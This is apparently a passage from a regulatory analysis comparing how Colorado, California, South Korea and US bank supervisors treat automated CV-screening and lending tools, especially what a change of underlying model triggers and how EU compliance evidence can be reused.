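Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter who independently agrees with a correct score would trigger the presumption. That criticism of the trigger is fair, but the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information. The CVs that recruiters judge before seeing a score would be good evidence of that. The employer cannot make this argument for applicants whose CVs nobody opened.

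### What a new model triggers in Colorado

Colorado treats a change in a system's use separately from other changes to the system, while the EU combines the two in its definition of substantial modification. In Colorado, an "intentional and substantial modification" is a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. A firm that turns a general tool into a hiring tool in this way becomes a developer. Replacing the model in a tool that still screens CVs does not meet this definition, however much the scores change.

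A "material update" includes any new version, model parameters or default settings that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, are likely to materially affect relevant outputs or performance. The new model in the firm's comparison reversed 130 of 1,000 decisions, so it qualifies. The firm must then notify deployers within a reasonable time. Public release notes are enough if the firm directly notifies each deployer that it has published them.

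The law does not require new tests or a new assessment. A builder could tell employers that the tool has a new model, disclose the limitations it knows about, and keep selling. But the words "reasonably should know" make it harder for a builder to plead ignorance if it ignores its supplier's change log. If the supplier publicly announces that it is rerouting requests to another model, the builder can hardly claim that it could not have known.

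Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a firm normally gets 60 days to cure a violation that can be cured, but the attorney general can skip this period for knowing or repeated violations. The attorney general has also promised, according to Crenshaw, to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt, but this promise is not binding.

### California

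California has two relevant sets of rules. One of them, its privacy regulations on automated decisions, applies from 1 January 2027. It covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, so a small employer may fall outside it. The firm of twelve probably does too, but its larger customers will need its help.

As Zweifel-Keegan explains, the California rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's also cover technology that assists it. A business avoids the California rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If recruiters read only the CVs that the firm's instructions require them to read, many applicants receive a decision without human involvement, so the employer should treat the tool as covered.

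A covered business must notify people before it uses the tool and explain how the tool works. On request, it must also tell them how the tool processed their information and how the business used the output. It must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

An exception covers hiring tools that solely assess a person's ability to do the job, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer needs the firm's accuracy and bias tests to know whether the tool meets those conditions. The lending version cannot use this exception, but it may fall outside the rules for another reason, since California's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers. Colorado's law applies to some data sets that California exempts (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), so a lender cannot assume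 that an exemption in one state holds in the other.

The privacy regulations also require a risk assessment for such decisions, and the business must update the assessment within 45 days of a material change in the processing. Whether a new model is a material change depends on its effects, which the employer can judge only if the builder sends it the comparison.

The second set of rules comes from California's Civil Rights Council and has applied since 1 October 2025. It applies the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools, including tools that only help a person decide. A vendor that screens applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent, so the builder may face a claim directly.

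The employment rules do not require bias testing, but a court may consider whether a firm tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and how the firm responded to the results. Under this standard, a bias test on a model that the supplier has since retired is weak evidence. A builder that wants to rely on its tests has to repeat them whenever the model changes, although no rule sets a date for retesting.

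### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, so they could begin in late January 2027 at the earliest. A builder should check whether the ministry has extended the grace period.

The Act imposes duties on "AI business operators", which are either companies that develop AI or companies that offer products or services using it. The model supplier is in the first group and the CV firm is in the second. An employer that only uses the tool in its own recruitment is probably a "user", and the applicant is an "affected person". The Act therefore places more of the burden on the builder than the American laws do.

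The South Korean Act lists hiring and loan screening among its high-impact areas, but a system must also be able to significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, officials indicated that few systems would qualify at first, because a person usually makes the final decision. The European Commission, by contrast, holds that a human decision-maker does not change the classification. The CV tool rejects people whose applications nobody reads, so the firm should not assume that the tool falls outside the high-impact category. Article 33 lets the firm ask the ministry to confirm whether the tool is high-impact, which is safer than deciding alone.

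Article 34 requires operators of high-impact AI to do the following:

- run a risk management plan
- explain the result, the main criteria behind it and the training data in outline, as far as technically feasible
- protect users and arrange human supervision
- keep documents that show what they did

The words "as far as technically feasible" help a builder that does not know how its supplier trained the model, but they do not allow it to invent a reason. Separately, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act lets people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision, or refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights. The employer would normally have to respond to these requests.

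The Act has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification. The duties continue after a model change, so the risk plan and the explanations have to describe the new model. The maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000). An operator that breaches Article 34 can be fined only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem.

### Bank supervisors and the lending version

A bank that buys the lending version will usually put it through model risk management, its procedure for preventing losses from wrong or misused models. American supervisors set out the standard approach in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. Staff who did not build the model check whether its design makes sense, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. For a model from an outside vendor, the bank asks for test results, runs its own tests where it cannot see the code, and plans what to do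 in case the vendor withdraws the model. A material change to the model requires new validation.

Comparing predictions with results is easier for loans than for job applications, because the bank eventually learns who repaid. If the tool predicts that 40 of 1,000 borrowers will default and 58 do, it probably understates the risk, because chance alone would rarely produce more than 52. But the bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The results may also take a year or more, and by then the supplier may have retired the model that made the predictions.

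On 17 April, the Federal Reserve and the two other main federal bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still covers validation, monitoring and vendor oversight, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), but American Banker quotes a sentence that excludes generative and agentic AI. The supervisors planned to ask the industry for information about such models but had not yet done so as of July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

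The guidance itself is also not enforceable. KPMG reports that supervisors will criticise a bank only if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law. Supervisors could still criticise a bank that lends based on scores it has never checked, and credit law applies whichever kind of model the bank uses.

If a bank uses a language model to extract facts from an application and a statistical scorecard to turn them into a credit score, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the extraction step, even though the scorecard will use the wrong figure if the language model misreads an income. The bank should validate the two together.

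### The duties side by side

| Law | Who must test | Who must explain | Who must provide human review | What a model change triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Builder | Deployer, on request | Builder designs it, deployer carries it out | New tests, and a new assessment if the modification is substantial |
| Colorado | Nobody expressly | Deployer, within 30 days of an adverse decision | Deployer, on request, if commercially reasonable | Notice to deployers if the update is material |
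| California, privacy | Nobody expressly, but the hiring exception depends on results | Covered business, before use and on request | Covered business, unless it offers an opt-out or an exception applies | Updated risk assessment if the change is material |
| California, employment | Nobody expressly, but tests count as evidence | No separate duty | No separate duty | Older bias tests lose weight |
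| South Korea, high-impact AI | Builder, as part of risk management | Builder, as far as feasible | Builder arranges supervision | Updated plan and explanations |
| US bank guidance (excludes generative AI) | Bank | Left to credit law | Covers review of the model, not of each loan | Fresh validation if the change is material |

### Reusing the EU evidence

The firm can reuse most of its methods and much of its paperwork. Its instructions for use already contain most of what Colorado requires from a developer. Its check of stated reasons helps with the letters to rejected applicants, and its logs contain the version number. The 14 days' notice it gives employers before switching models would probably count as a reasonable time in Colorado.

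The test results are harder to reuse outside Europe. The 1,000 reference applications came from European applicants, and the diploma table matches European qualifications. An 87% agreement with a panel in Lyon is poor evidence of how the tool treats applicants in Denver, and no evidence of how it treats CVs in Korean. The firm needs new applications and a local panel for each market. It also has to regroup its results by age for the United States, because American age discrimination law protects people from the age of 40, and a comparison that splits applicants at 50 could hide a problem among those in their forties.

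The declaration of conformity and the CE marking have no legal effect in any of these places. The EU's six-month minimum for logs is also too short. Colorado deployers must keep records showing their compliance for at least three years after a decision, and California's employment rules require data from automated hiring tools to be kept for four years. The firm should set the retention period separately for each market, since keeping European applicants' data for four years just because California requires it would be hard to justify under the GDPR.
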